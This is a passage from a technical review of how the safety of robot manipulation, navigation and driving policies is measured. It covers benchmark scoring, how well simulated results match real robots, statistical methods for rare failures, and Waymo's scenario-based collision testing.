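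Two of the eight limits recorded no violations. No policy exceeded the torque limit, which is the rating of the arm's four strongest joints and is lenient for its wrist. No policy broke the slip limit in the tabletop tasks either, possibly because its formula seems to measure an object's height relative to where it started, so a glass that slipped from 30 cm back down to the table would pass. In a small trial with a real arm, by contrast, people watching the videos found that the object had slipped or dropped early in 6 of the 28 episodes in which the robot lifted it. A tester should check every limit on a few deliberately bad episodes before trusting a score of zero.

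Adding a limit takes little time if the recordings contain the right measurements. *SafeVLA-Bench* tried a ninth limit, on twisting forces, and rescored 600 episodes in 1.3 seconds. It left this limit out of the official score because it could not justify any particular threshold. Testers should save the raw forces and positions, not just the verdicts, so that they can apply a better threshold later.

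### Why success and safety rank policies differently

As noted earlier, the fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In the kitchen, 38–56% of each policy's successes broke at least one limit. These four kitchen policies show how the ranking depends on the measure:

| Policy | Success | Safe episodes | Unsafe successes, as a share of all episodes | Severity index |
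|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 0.255 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 0.195 |
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine kitchen policies but came sixth on safety. It was no safer than GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, though it succeeded almost twice as often. The safety figures for the first three policies are too close to rank with confidence, and the first two policies started from different random seeds than the other two.

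π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, but only because it seldom succeeded. Its violations were the most severe of the nine. Across 18,000 episodes from both benchmarks, policies broke a limit in 58% of failed attempts and 22% of successful ones, so a tester who examines only successes misses many violations.

In the kitchen results, pushing a salt shaker 6 mm is enough to make an episode unsafe, so some unsafe episodes were not dangerous. These results are therefore not comparable with the table-clearing robot's injury limit.

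The task itself may cause some violations. When the robot had to move an item from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful episode. Either the policies share a flaw or the robot can hardly do the task within the limits. If a skilled remote operator also breaks the limit every time, the tester should reconsider the limit or the task.

### Training on the safety score

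*SafeVLA-Bench* also used the scores to improve a policy. From 1,600 runs of π0.5 on one set of tabletop tasks, it formed 607 pairs of successful episodes, each with a safe and an unsafe episode from the same starting state. The paper then trained the model to prefer the safe one, using direct preference optimisation, a method also common for language models. Over three training runs, the average share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training on randomly chosen safe successes raised the share of safe episodes only to 86.0%.

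This shows that the labels contain information that success rates lack, since both episodes in every pair had succeeded. But nearly all the unsafe successes in the training data involved moving another object by more than 5 mm, so the model mainly learned not to move other objects. Training and testing also used the same limits. A developer who does this should keep some safety metrics out of training, because a policy can learn to satisfy a particular threshold without becoming gentler in other ways.

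### Damage that builds up

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, score damage to objects and to the robot instead of applying one force limit to everything. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses health when something damages it. At every time step, the software divides the contact forces into a part along the object's acceleration, *F*∥, which is typical of impacts, and a part across it, *F*⊥, which is typical of squeezing. It then calculates

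load = α*F*∥ + β*F*⊥

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

The tester chooses α, β, Λ and the threshold. A paper cup survives a fall better than a squeeze, so its β should be high. Suppose a wine glass has a threshold of 30 N and loses 0.5 points per step for each newton above it. A load of 34 N lowers its score by 2 points per step, to 94 after three steps. The robot would then fail the benchmark's test for safe completion, which requires every object to stay above 95. The same load is far below the 200 N limit in *SafeVLA-Bench*.

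*OopsieVerse* has similar formulas for heat and liquids, so it can detect water on a laptop, but they work in only one of its two simulators. Each of its 32 tasks offers both a harmful shortcut and a safe way to reach the goal. The main drawback is that someone has to choose the numbers for each kind of object. The formula as written also depends on the length of a time step, so halving the step doubles the damage from a steady squeeze unless the tester also halves Λ.

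### Rules about the order of events

A robot that touches raw chicken and then a clean bowl does nothing visibly wrong at any single moment. *MANIGUARD* (2026) points out that recent safety tests based on LIBERO mainly check one moment at a time, so they are poor at detecting errors in the order of actions.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines safety rules using ten templates in temporal logic. For example, once a robot has touched raw food, it must be sanitised before it touches anything clean. It must also keep a stable grip on an object until it releases it, and the released object must come to rest. The rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "microwavable", so testers can apply them to new objects without rewriting them.

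Each rule has a yes-or-no result, so a wobble and a dropped glass can count as the same violation. For more detail, Huang and colleagues restart the check once the robot has recovered, then report the number of violations and the time in violation per occasion when the rule applied. If one robot loses its grip in 10 of 100 grasps and another in 4 of 20, the second has fewer failures but is twice as likely to fail on each grasp. The rate per grasp is better for comparing skill. To estimate residual risk, the tester also needs to know how many grasps the robot makes in an hour of use.

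### Contact that a simulator hides

A mobile robot can also hit things on its way to the table. Pham, Luong and Le (2026) introduced VLN-SAFE in *Successful but Unsafe* to measure these collisions. They tested six navigation agents, which follow instructions such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table", on 1,839 simulated routes. The simulator keeps each agent on a map of the unobstructed floor. If a forward step would take the agent off the map, the usual setting lets it slide along the edge, while a stricter setting blocks the step. They count a contact whenever the map shortens a step.

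With sliding, 38.5–56.8% of successful episodes involved contact. Blocking lowered the agents' success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav, the most successful agent with sliding, fell from 67.5% to 31.4%. Much of its measured success therefore depended on sliding, a setting that few papers report.

Blocking also reduced the share of successes that involved contact for five of the six agents, even though all six got stuck far more often. Many episodes in which an agent had touched a wall and slid past it now failed, so they no longer counted as successes. A tester who looked only at unsafe successes might conclude that the agents had become safer.

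Measured contact rates also depend on the detection method. Some software records a collision only when an agent barely moves after a forward command. When agents could slide along obstacles, this check missed 78–88% of the episodes with contact. For one agent, it detected contact in 6.4% of successful episodes instead of 41.7%.

Whether an evaluation counts steps in contact or separate contacts can change its conclusion. Pham and colleagues built a guard that stops the agent before a likely collision and turns it away. With blocking, the guard reduced OmniNav's steps in contact from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, but separate contacts rose from 3.4 to 6.3 because one long push became several short ones. Both numbers matter for a robot near people, since a long push could trap someone's foot and each new contact could be another blow. VLN-SAFE does not measure force or damage.

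### People and automatic judges

The largest omission from these scores is harm to people. *SafeVLA-Bench* has no people in its scenes, VLN-SAFE has no moving people, and *OopsieVerse* tracks the health of objects and the robot but not of people. LIBERO-Safety includes simulated hands but doesn't grade how badly the robot would hurt them.

To score contact with a person, a tester would need to record the body part, the shape of the object that touched it, the peak force, how long the contact lasted and whether the person could move away. The simulated person also has to move realistically, because an arm that gives way is struck with less force than one fixed in place.

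One alternative is to have a vision-language model watch an episode and judge whether the robot hit anyone. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested this in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* using TouchSafeBench, a set of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. They showed GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 images from three moments of each clip. In one task, the models had to decide whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, they had to predict collisions.

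The models' best Macro-F1 on either task was 56%, while a human expert reached 74% on the same kind of evidence. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three answers. Contact with the surroundings was the hardest to recognise, even for the expert, because no camera showed the robot's whole body and light contact left no visible trace. Newer models may score higher, but they can't detect contact that the images don't show.

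The test used equal numbers of clips for each answer, which makes the models look more useful than they would be in practice. On average across models and image types, they recognised 39% of collisions with a person and correctly labelled 76–79% of safe clips. If 10 clips out of 10,000 showed the robot hitting someone, a model with those error rates would identify about four of them and raise more than 2,000 false alarms. In a simulator, testers should use its contact records instead. On a real robot, such a model could at most help choose which videos people review first.

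## Checking that simulated results hold on real robots

A simulator's contact records show exactly what happened in the simulation, but a real arm might have touched something else or hit the same object harder. Testers still have to look for rare harms mainly in simulation, because real tests would take too long and put people at risk. Kim ran 30,000 simulated pick-and-place episodes in under 14 hours on one workstation.

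If a simulation gives the gripper too much friction, the robot will hold glasses that it would drop in a real kitchen. The simulated images may lack the reflections that make a policy misjudge a clear glass. The simulation may also leave out the time the policy takes to compute. Simulated people usually follow scripts, so they don't snatch back a glass when the robot is slow. Any of these errors can make the robot look safer than it is, and some can make it look more dangerous.

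### Choosing a test environment

| Environment | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Fast and repeatable; records every contact and force | Needs a model of every object; poor at cloth, cables and people |
| Reconstruction of a real scene | Images closely match one real place | Slow to build; contact physics still simulated |
| Learned video world model | New objects and settings need only an edited image | No force measurements; can invent or lose objects |
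| Real robot | Real physics, images and delays | Slow, expensive and dangerous |

Reconstruction takes about an hour per scene, according to Yang and colleagues, so it is more practical for a few important kitchens than for thousands of varied ones. A tester could search for failures in a physics simulator or a video model, then repeat the worst ones on a real robot with props instead of people.

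Regulators of automated driving require evidence about the simulator itself. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles name five properties of a credible simulation toolchain: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how competently people use it, and whether it suits the assessment in question. Manufacturers compare both the complete toolchain and its parts, such as the sensor and vehicle models, with physical tests. A robot maker could similarly check the simulated gripper friction, camera images and delays separately before comparing whole episodes. Otherwise, two errors might cancel each other out in the test scenes but not in other homes.

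### What a high correlation means

Researchers usually run the same several policies in simulation and on real robots, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a simulated benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.96 with real results for picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were positive but less certain. *X2Real* recreated a real test scene and reached 0.96 for general manipulation, but only 0.74 across all tasks.

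Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated without being equal. If three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real episodes and in 50%, 30% and 10% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also notes that Pearson correlation, the usual measure, can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and that it does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

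One alternative is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the tester finds the policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order against it and takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. The measure is the average of these differences over all policies. Suppose policies with real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50% score 50%, 30% and 40% in simulation. The simulator swaps the last two, so the differences are 0, 10 and 10 percentage points and the average is about 7.

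Agreement between rankings of only a few policies is weak evidence that simulated results hold on real robots. Yang and colleagues found that RoboLab-120 ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots, but a random order would match one time in 24.

For safety, testers also need to know whether the same episodes are unsafe in simulation and on the real robot. Suppose they run 1,000 matched episodes, and 20 are unsafe in simulation and a different 20 are unsafe on the real robot. The unsafe rates are the same and the two settings agree on 96% of episodes, but the simulator predicted none of the real unsafe episodes. Testers should therefore report the share of real unsafe episodes that the simulator predicts and the share of its unsafe predictions that are correct. Since policies often sample their movements randomly, testers should run each starting position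 several times in both settings.

### Agreement on success without agreement on safety

*MANIGUARD* provides unusually direct evidence that a simulator can predict task success well but safety poorly. It compares three fine-tuned VLAs in simulation and on a real Franka arm. In one task, the robot retrieves an item from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the other, it opens a drawer without disturbing nearby objects. Some episodes use altered scenes, with a recoloured target or moved objects. Each row below is based on 90 simulated and 90 real episodes.

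| Task and scene | Successes, simulated | Successes, real | Unsafe, simulated | Unsafe, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, original | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Tableware, altered | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, original | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, altered | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |

Across the twelve combinations of policy, task and scene, the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for unsafe episodes. Even where the total numbers of unsafe episodes look similar, the results for individual policies can differ. In the altered drawer scenes, GR00T N1.6 was the least safe of the three policies in simulation and the safest on the real arm, while the reverse was true of π0.5.

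The simulated scenes only approximately matched the real ones. An operator judged the real episodes and software judged the simulated ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. But the simulator recorded no violations in any of the benchmark's 5,775 tableware episodes, including those without a real counterpart, so either its physics made toppling too unlikely or its checks were too lenient.

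The two results can differ like this because a small error in position or friction can determine whether the arm knocks over a wine glass without affecting whether the cup it is carrying ends up on the tray. Developers also tend to tune simulators for success. In one study discussed below, the researchers adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize the policy's success rate.

### Correcting the simulator with real episodes

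In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduced SureSim, which combines many simulated episodes with a few real ones. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for correcting a large set of easily obtained predictions with a small set of accurate measurements.

The tester runs *n* episodes both on the real robot and in simulation, and another *N* in simulation only. Let *Y* be a real result and *f* the simulated result for the same scene. The estimate of real performance is

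estimate = (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) + (1/(*n* + *N*)) Σ *f*ⱼ

The first sum covers the *n* paired episodes and measures the simulator's average error. The second covers all the simulated episodes.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a robot knocks something over, and runs 100 episodes both on the real robot and in simulation. The robot knocks something over in both versions of 7 episodes, only in the real version of 5, and only in the simulated version of 1. The rate is therefore 12% on the real robot and 8% in simulation, so the simulated rate is 4 percentage points too low. The tester also runs 2,000 episodes in simulation only, and the rate across all 2,100 simulated episodes is 9%. Adding the 4-point correction gives an estimated real-world rate of 13%.

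The paired differences have a variance of about 0.058, so the standard error is

√(0.058/100 + 0.09 × 0.91/2,100) ≈ 0.025

The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 18%, while the 100 real episodes alone would give about 6% to 18%. Without simulation, the same precision would take roughly 170 real episodes. This calculation uses a normal approximation, but SureSim uses a stricter method that is valid for any number of episodes.

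Adding more simulated episodes would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 paired differences. Simulation helps only if these differences vary less than the real results, as they do here (0.058 compared with 0.106).

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored progress on the task rather than safety. With 60 paired evaluations, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for a policy trained on one task and by over 20% for a fine-tuned π0. They used the same random seeds in simulation and on the real robot, and averaged 20 simulated runs around each real starting position, to reduce random differences between the two.

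How much simulation helped depended on which scenes the researchers included. With four starting positions for π0, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulator could distinguish hard positions from easy ones but could not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. A safety tester may have the same problem if a simulator shows that crowded tables are dangerous but not which crowded table will lead to an accident.

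SureSim's guarantee also requires the real and simulated episodes to come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the additional simulated objects came from a different collection, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models existed. If those objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the correction would not remove the resulting bias.

### When real harm occurs once or never

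Prediction-powered inference needs failures in the paired episodes to measure how often the simulator misses them. Suppose 60 paired episodes contain no injuries in simulation or on the real robot, and the simulator's overall injury rate is one in 10,000. Every paired difference is zero, so the normal approximation would treat the simulator as error-free and put the true rate at almost exactly one in 10,000. But 60 real episodes without an injury rule out only rates above about 4.9%, at 95% confidence. A valid method has to allow for injuries that the simulator misses, so more simulation cannot bring the upper limit on the true rate far below 4.9%.

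If the real robot then injures someone in one of the 60 episodes and the simulated robot does not, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 1.7%. The upper limit from the real episodes alone is about 7.7%. If the simulator also showed that injury, the estimate would stay at 0.01%, but one match is weak evidence that the simulator would reproduce the next injury.

To show that the simulator misses fewer than 5 injuries in 100 million episodes, a tester would again need about 60 million real episodes. The method is therefore more useful for frequent events, such as dropped objects, or for quantities that can be measured in every episode, such as the peak force or the closest distance between the arm and a dummy hand. Estimating an injury rate from those measurements requires separate evidence.

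### From 97.65% to zero

The largest reported disagreement is between two simulators. Kim fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on part of LIBERO, where it then succeeded in 97.65% of episodes, but the same model failed all 68 scenarios in ROBOGATE, Kim's own test suite. LIBERO runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator and ROBOGATE on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Kim concludes that success on academic benchmarks does not predict whether a robot is ready for industry.

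This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. All seven VLA entries scored zero, even with ordinary lighting and standard objects. When every model fails every scenario, the most likely explanation is a problem with how the models were connected to the test.

Several details suggest that the test setup may have contributed to the failures. The fine-tuned GR00T model expects images from a front camera and a wrist camera, but the described setup supplies only one image, captured from the screen. The software multiplies the models' position commands by 0.02 metres and their rotation commands by 0.05 radians, and the wrong scale would make an arm stop short or overshoot. GR00T missed the object all 68 times, after an average of 2.2 seconds. Another model, SmolVLA, had collisions in 66 scenarios, and Kim suggests that a mismatch in the scale of its movements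 caused them.

A scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, which Kim argues is evidence that the test software works. But that controller calculates joint positions directly, so its success does not show that the VLAs received suitable images or that the software converted their commands correctly. The paper is also inconsistent about what changed between tests. It describes the environment, camera and starting conditions as fixed in one passage, but lists different objects, tables and camera placements in another.

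Yang and colleagues' results make it unlikely that Isaac Sim alone causes VLAs to fail in every episode. Their benchmark also uses Isaac Sim, but with cameras placed to match the real robots on which the policies trained. A version of GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 7.2% of episodes and π0 in 5.0%, although these scores are low and come from different tasks.

A tester could find the cause by changing one part at a time:

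1. Replay recorded LIBERO commands in Isaac Sim and check that the arm follows the same path.
2. Save the images that the model receives and compare them with its training images.
3. Rebuild one LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim with the same cameras and objects.
4. If the model succeeds there, replace the objects, lighting and camera positions one by one.

If the model still failed at the third step, with correct commands and both cameras, the remaining suspects would be rendering and physics.

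A faulty connection can also make a robot look safe. The fine-tuned GR00T model had no collisions in ROBOGATE, possibly because it never grasped anything. *MANIGUARD* separates such cases by recording whether the robot touched a relevant object. Three VLAs without fine-tuning appeared safe in 78–83% of simulated episodes, but when they touched a relevant object, they broke a safety rule 30–54% of the time.

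### Video models as simulators

A video world model learns to predict camera images instead of calculating forces. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The policy receives images from four cameras and outputs a series of robot poses. The video model then predicts what the cameras would see next, and the policy uses those predicted images to choose its next poses.

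One study checked a video model's predictions against real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Including later tests on altered scenes, the study ran more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that another learned simulator gave slightly higher scores than real trials did. Testers therefore have to measure the bias of each simulator. A simulator that underestimates success can also miss hazards, because a simulated robot that never reaches a glass can't knock it over.

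The DeepMind researchers also used an image editor to add hazards to the scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid while scissors were lying on the keyboard. The real robot behaved the same way when the researchers recreated these scenes with props.

This shows that the method can find real problems without endangering anyone, but the paper gives no rate of agreement on unsafe episodes, so it is unclear how many problems the method misses. The model still handles contact with small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, which is too short for most table-clearing.

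### Searching for the worst plausible outcome

The same action can have different outcomes. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans, the beans may or may not spill, and a video model that generates one future may show only the harmless outcome. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the harmful one. It takes a description such as "the coffee beans spill" and adjusts the random noise from which the model generates its video. A vision-language model judges whether the event occurs. The method also keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, so that the search doesn't produce impossible videos.

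Seo and colleagues tested the method on 100 recorded failures in six manipulation tasks. Given the first images and the robot's actions, it predicted 94% of the failures, compared with 54% for random generation. It also predicted failure for some attempts that had succeeded. They argue that these predictions are not necessarily false alarms, since the robot may have succeeded by luck, and say many of the flagged attempts looked risky.

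This argument is plausible, and a further experiment gives it some support. π0.5 succeeded in 71% of attempts after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations with little weight on the flagged ones, compared with 39% when all demonstrations were weighted equally. But one successful recording can't show whether a particular alarm was false. A tester would have to repeat the same actions on a real robot. If the actions fail 10% of the time, 20 repetitions have an 88% chance of including at least one failure.

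The method is better used to choose which scenes to try on a real robot than to estimate a failure rate from the share of steered videos that end badly, because it deliberately searches for failures.

A video model also can't show a harm it has never learned to depict. Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model towards a crash before and after training it on recordings of collisions. In one scene, the original model made the other car vanish, while the retrained model showed the crash. A model trained mainly on successful robot demonstrations might never show a glass breaking. Before treating a lack of predicted accidents as evidence of safety, testers should give the model the opening images and actions from real accidents and check that it predicts them.

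## What a collision rate on curated scenes can certify

Suppose a simulator matches the real robot perfectly, and the table-clearing robot completes 200 episodes on curated scenes without a collision, meaning any contact that could injure someone. What the developer can conclude depends on how ambitious the conclusion is:

| Conclusion | What it requires | Are curated scenes enough? |
|---|---|---|
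| This failure exists | One episode that testers can reproduce | Yes |
| The new version is worse than the last on these scenes | The same scenes and scoring, and an idea of how much results vary by chance | Yes |
| Policy A beats policy B on these scenes | Enough matched episodes to rule out luck | Yes |
| The robot has a given competence | Scenes that represent the skill, and a standard for passing | Only within the range they cover |
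| Harm in use is below a limit | A huge number of independent episodes, with known exposure | No |

A single collision proves that a failure exists, however testers found the scene, as long as the scene could occur in a home. Finding no collisions is much weaker evidence that no failure exists. If a fault causes a collision in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 200 episodes has an 82% chance of missing it.

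Curated scenes also work well for checking whether an update has made the robot worse. Suppose the old version collided in 10 of 200 episodes, and the new one collides in 16 when started from the same states. Eight of the collisions are new, and two of the old ones no longer happen. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so testers should run more episodes before blaming the update. Engineers can replay the eight new collisions in the meantime.

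### Comparing two policies

Robot researchers often compare policies after very few trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number on real robots at 10 to 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Among those that reported the number of real trials per condition, the most common number was 10. Even with 20 trials per policy, a difference of 14 successes to 10 (20 percentage points) could easily be due to chance.

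Starting both policies from the same states reduces the number of episodes needed to compare them. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap at the usual statistical standards, if the two policies have different outcomes in 30% of pairs. Collision rates are harder to compare because collisions are rarer. A tester would need about 2,300 unmatched episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% collision rate from a 1% rate.

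Testers can often stop earlier if one policy is clearly better, but they can't just repeat an ordinary significance test after every trial, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. A sequential test allows for this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one called STEP, which handles success-or-failure results and comes close to minimising the expected number of trials. Snyder and colleagues extend the idea to graded scores. Their method starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

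1 + ξ(*r*_new − *r*_old)

The results *r* lie between 0 and 1, and the method sets ξ, also between 0 and 1, using only earlier trials. The tester declares the new policy better if the evidence score reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks it. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair in which only the other policy succeeds halves it, so eight wins without a loss are enough to declare the new policy better.

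On existing robot data, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials. Part of this reduction comes from graded scores. Abuelsamen cites a gap that took 80 trials to establish with pass/fail scores but 18 with graded scores. A safety tester could use a severity score like the one in *SafeVLA-Bench*, but the average score can improve while the rare severe cases get worse.

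Even a convincing difference in collision rate between two policies applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. Suppose policy A collides in 1% of scenes where someone reaches across the table and 6% of scenes with a toddler, while policy B collides in 3% and 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, B has the lower overall rate, 2.5% against 3.5%. If reaching scenes are ten times as common as toddler scenes in actual use, A has the lower rate, about 1.5% against 2.9%.

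### A planner that could not see the road

A comparison can also measure the wrong thing even with plenty of data. This happened with nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 driving scenes, mostly from Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it to compare planners, networks that choose a car's path for the next three seconds, usually from camera images. In this open-loop test, software measures how far the predicted path is from the human driver's and counts a collision if a car on the predicted path would overlap a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

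*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received no images. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent movement and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average path error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. The small network collided in 0.19% of samples, compared with 0.14% for VAD and 0.31% for UniAD, another leading planner. Out of 4,819 samples, it collided in two or three more than VAD did.

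Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, noted that the recent path came from a human driver, so it might leak the answer. They removed it and gave their network only the car's current motion and the command. It collided in 0.37% of samples. VAD and UniAD, which also received the car's motion, collided in 0.33% and 0.37%.

About 74% of the nuScenes data is straight driving. The human driver had already chosen a suitable speed and direction, so keeping to them was usually safe for another three seconds. VAD seems to have relied on that speed and direction. When Li and colleagues replaced all its camera images with blanks, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its collision rate rose only from 0.33% to 0.54%. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain slightly lowered the rate. When they instead set the car's speed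 to zero in VAD's input, the rate rose to 8%.

The scoring software also recorded collisions that never happened. It mapped the surroundings onto a grid of half-metre squares, which made nearby objects look larger than they were. Zhai and colleagues found that the software counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none of those drivers had hit anything. Enlarging the squares to 0.6 metres raised this to 3%. These errors are far larger than the differences between the planners. Li and colleagues used squares of 0.1 metres and corrected another error, in which the software ignored changes in the car's heading as the car turned.

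The collision rate also did not penalize a car for driving off the road, which is a serious danger. When Li and colleagues counted paths that crossed the edge of the road, their network did worse (2.9%) than VAD (2.5%) and UniAD (1.6%). UniAD has an optional step that moves the planned path away from other vehicles. In a separate comparison, this step reduced the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased road-edge crossings from 1.7% to 7.8%.

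Closed-loop testing would fix some of these faults. The planner's own decisions would determine the car's speed and position, so errors would build up, and a planner without cameras would probably leave the road at the first unexpected bend. Other road users could also react to the car, if the simulator models them well, whereas in nuScenes they follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. But a closed-loop test can still have a coarse grid, too many easy scenes or no penalty for leaving the road. Li and colleagues also warn that simulated images and behaviour differ from those in the real world.

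Researchers continued to compete on the nuScenes collision rate. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a rate 38.7% lower than UniAD's. UniAD's rate was 0.31%, so the difference is about six collisions in 5,000 samples. The paper also reports better results in a closed-loop simulator, which are stronger evidence.

Most robot benchmarks are already closed-loop, but the vision-language-action models in *LIBERO-PRO* still scored well on standard scenes by repeating memorized movements. Testers should therefore also run the policy with blank camera images to check that it uses the camera input.

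### Waymo's test of one competence

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses curated scenes to test how well its car avoids a collision, or makes it less severe, when another road user suddenly does something dangerous (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*).

Waymo's engineers start with combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres and road features, and remove those that can't occur in the operating domain or can't lead to a conflict. They check the list against crash databases, recordings of near misses and the company's driving data. When Waymo expanded from the suburbs of Phoenix to central Phoenix and San Francisco, the engineers kept the general scenarios and looked for differences between the areas. Crowds of pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco, for example, so they added scenes in which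 someone steps out of a crowd into the car's path. A robot maker that moved from offices to family homes could likewise add scenes with toddlers.

The resulting set had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, defined by the type of conflict and the other road user. The car has to do at least as well as a reference model on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. It has to meet this standard in every group, so good results in one can't make up for bad results in another. It also has to meet it for all vehicle conflicts combined, and for all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined.

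The reference model, called NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. Its reaction time comes from data on human drivers and is shorter when the danger develops quickly. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever has the best outcome. No human driver is always this attentive. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced serious injury risk by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

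Waymo concentrates on scenarios that can distinguish good drivers from bad ones. If the reference model avoids a collision easily, or can't avoid it at all, the scenario adds little to the comparison. Engineers vary the model's reaction time and add scenarios if its collision rate in each group of scenarios doesn't change significantly. As a result, the collision rate depends partly on how difficult the engineers made the scenario set. Kusano and colleagues say that the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, and that the test isn't meant to estimate a crash rate.

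Waymo's car met the standard in every group. To check coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on road tests in which a safety driver had taken over. Its existing scenario set didn't cover 106 of these (25%), and in 46 of the 106 a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo then added new scenarios. Its set had these gaps even after more than ten years of road testing, so a first set of household scenes would probably miss more.

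Passing also depends on Waymo's own judgement. The company chooses the reference model's reaction time and can make the standard stricter or more lenient, though it uses a stricter one for pedestrians and cyclists. In one group of pedestrian scenes, a new release had more collisions than the previous one because it braked hard where the previous one had passed close by. It still met the standard, and the engineers considered its behaviour more cautious, so they made no changes. This was reasonable, but such decisions are easier to trust if the rule for making them is set before the test.

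Any proof of competence applies only to the conditions in the test. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) certifies simulated robots by counting an episode as a failure if the robot either fails its task or exceeds a safety limit. Each condition was tested over 10,000 episodes. One policy, which had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, failed in 2.9% of episodes in normal conditions, within the paper's 5% limit. With strong random noise in its observations and movements, it failed in 68%. Another policy never exceeded the safety limit in 10,000 episodes, which puts the true rate of violations below about 0.04%. That bound applies to the simulator's starting states in normal conditions and doesn't extend to anything the simulator leaves out.

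### Tuning to known scenes

Once developers know the test scenes, they can improve the score without making the robot safer. Yang and colleagues criticise benchmarks such as LIBERO for often using nearly identical environments for training and testing. The policies in their own study learned only from recordings of real robots, so they couldn't have adapted to the simulator's quirks.

A score can become misleading even if nobody trains on the test scenes. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a policy, each with a true collision rate of 5%, tests each in 200 episodes and publishes the best result. The average version has 10 collisions, but the luckiest will typically have four or five, so the published rate will be about half the true one. The team can avoid this error by testing the chosen version again on new episodes.

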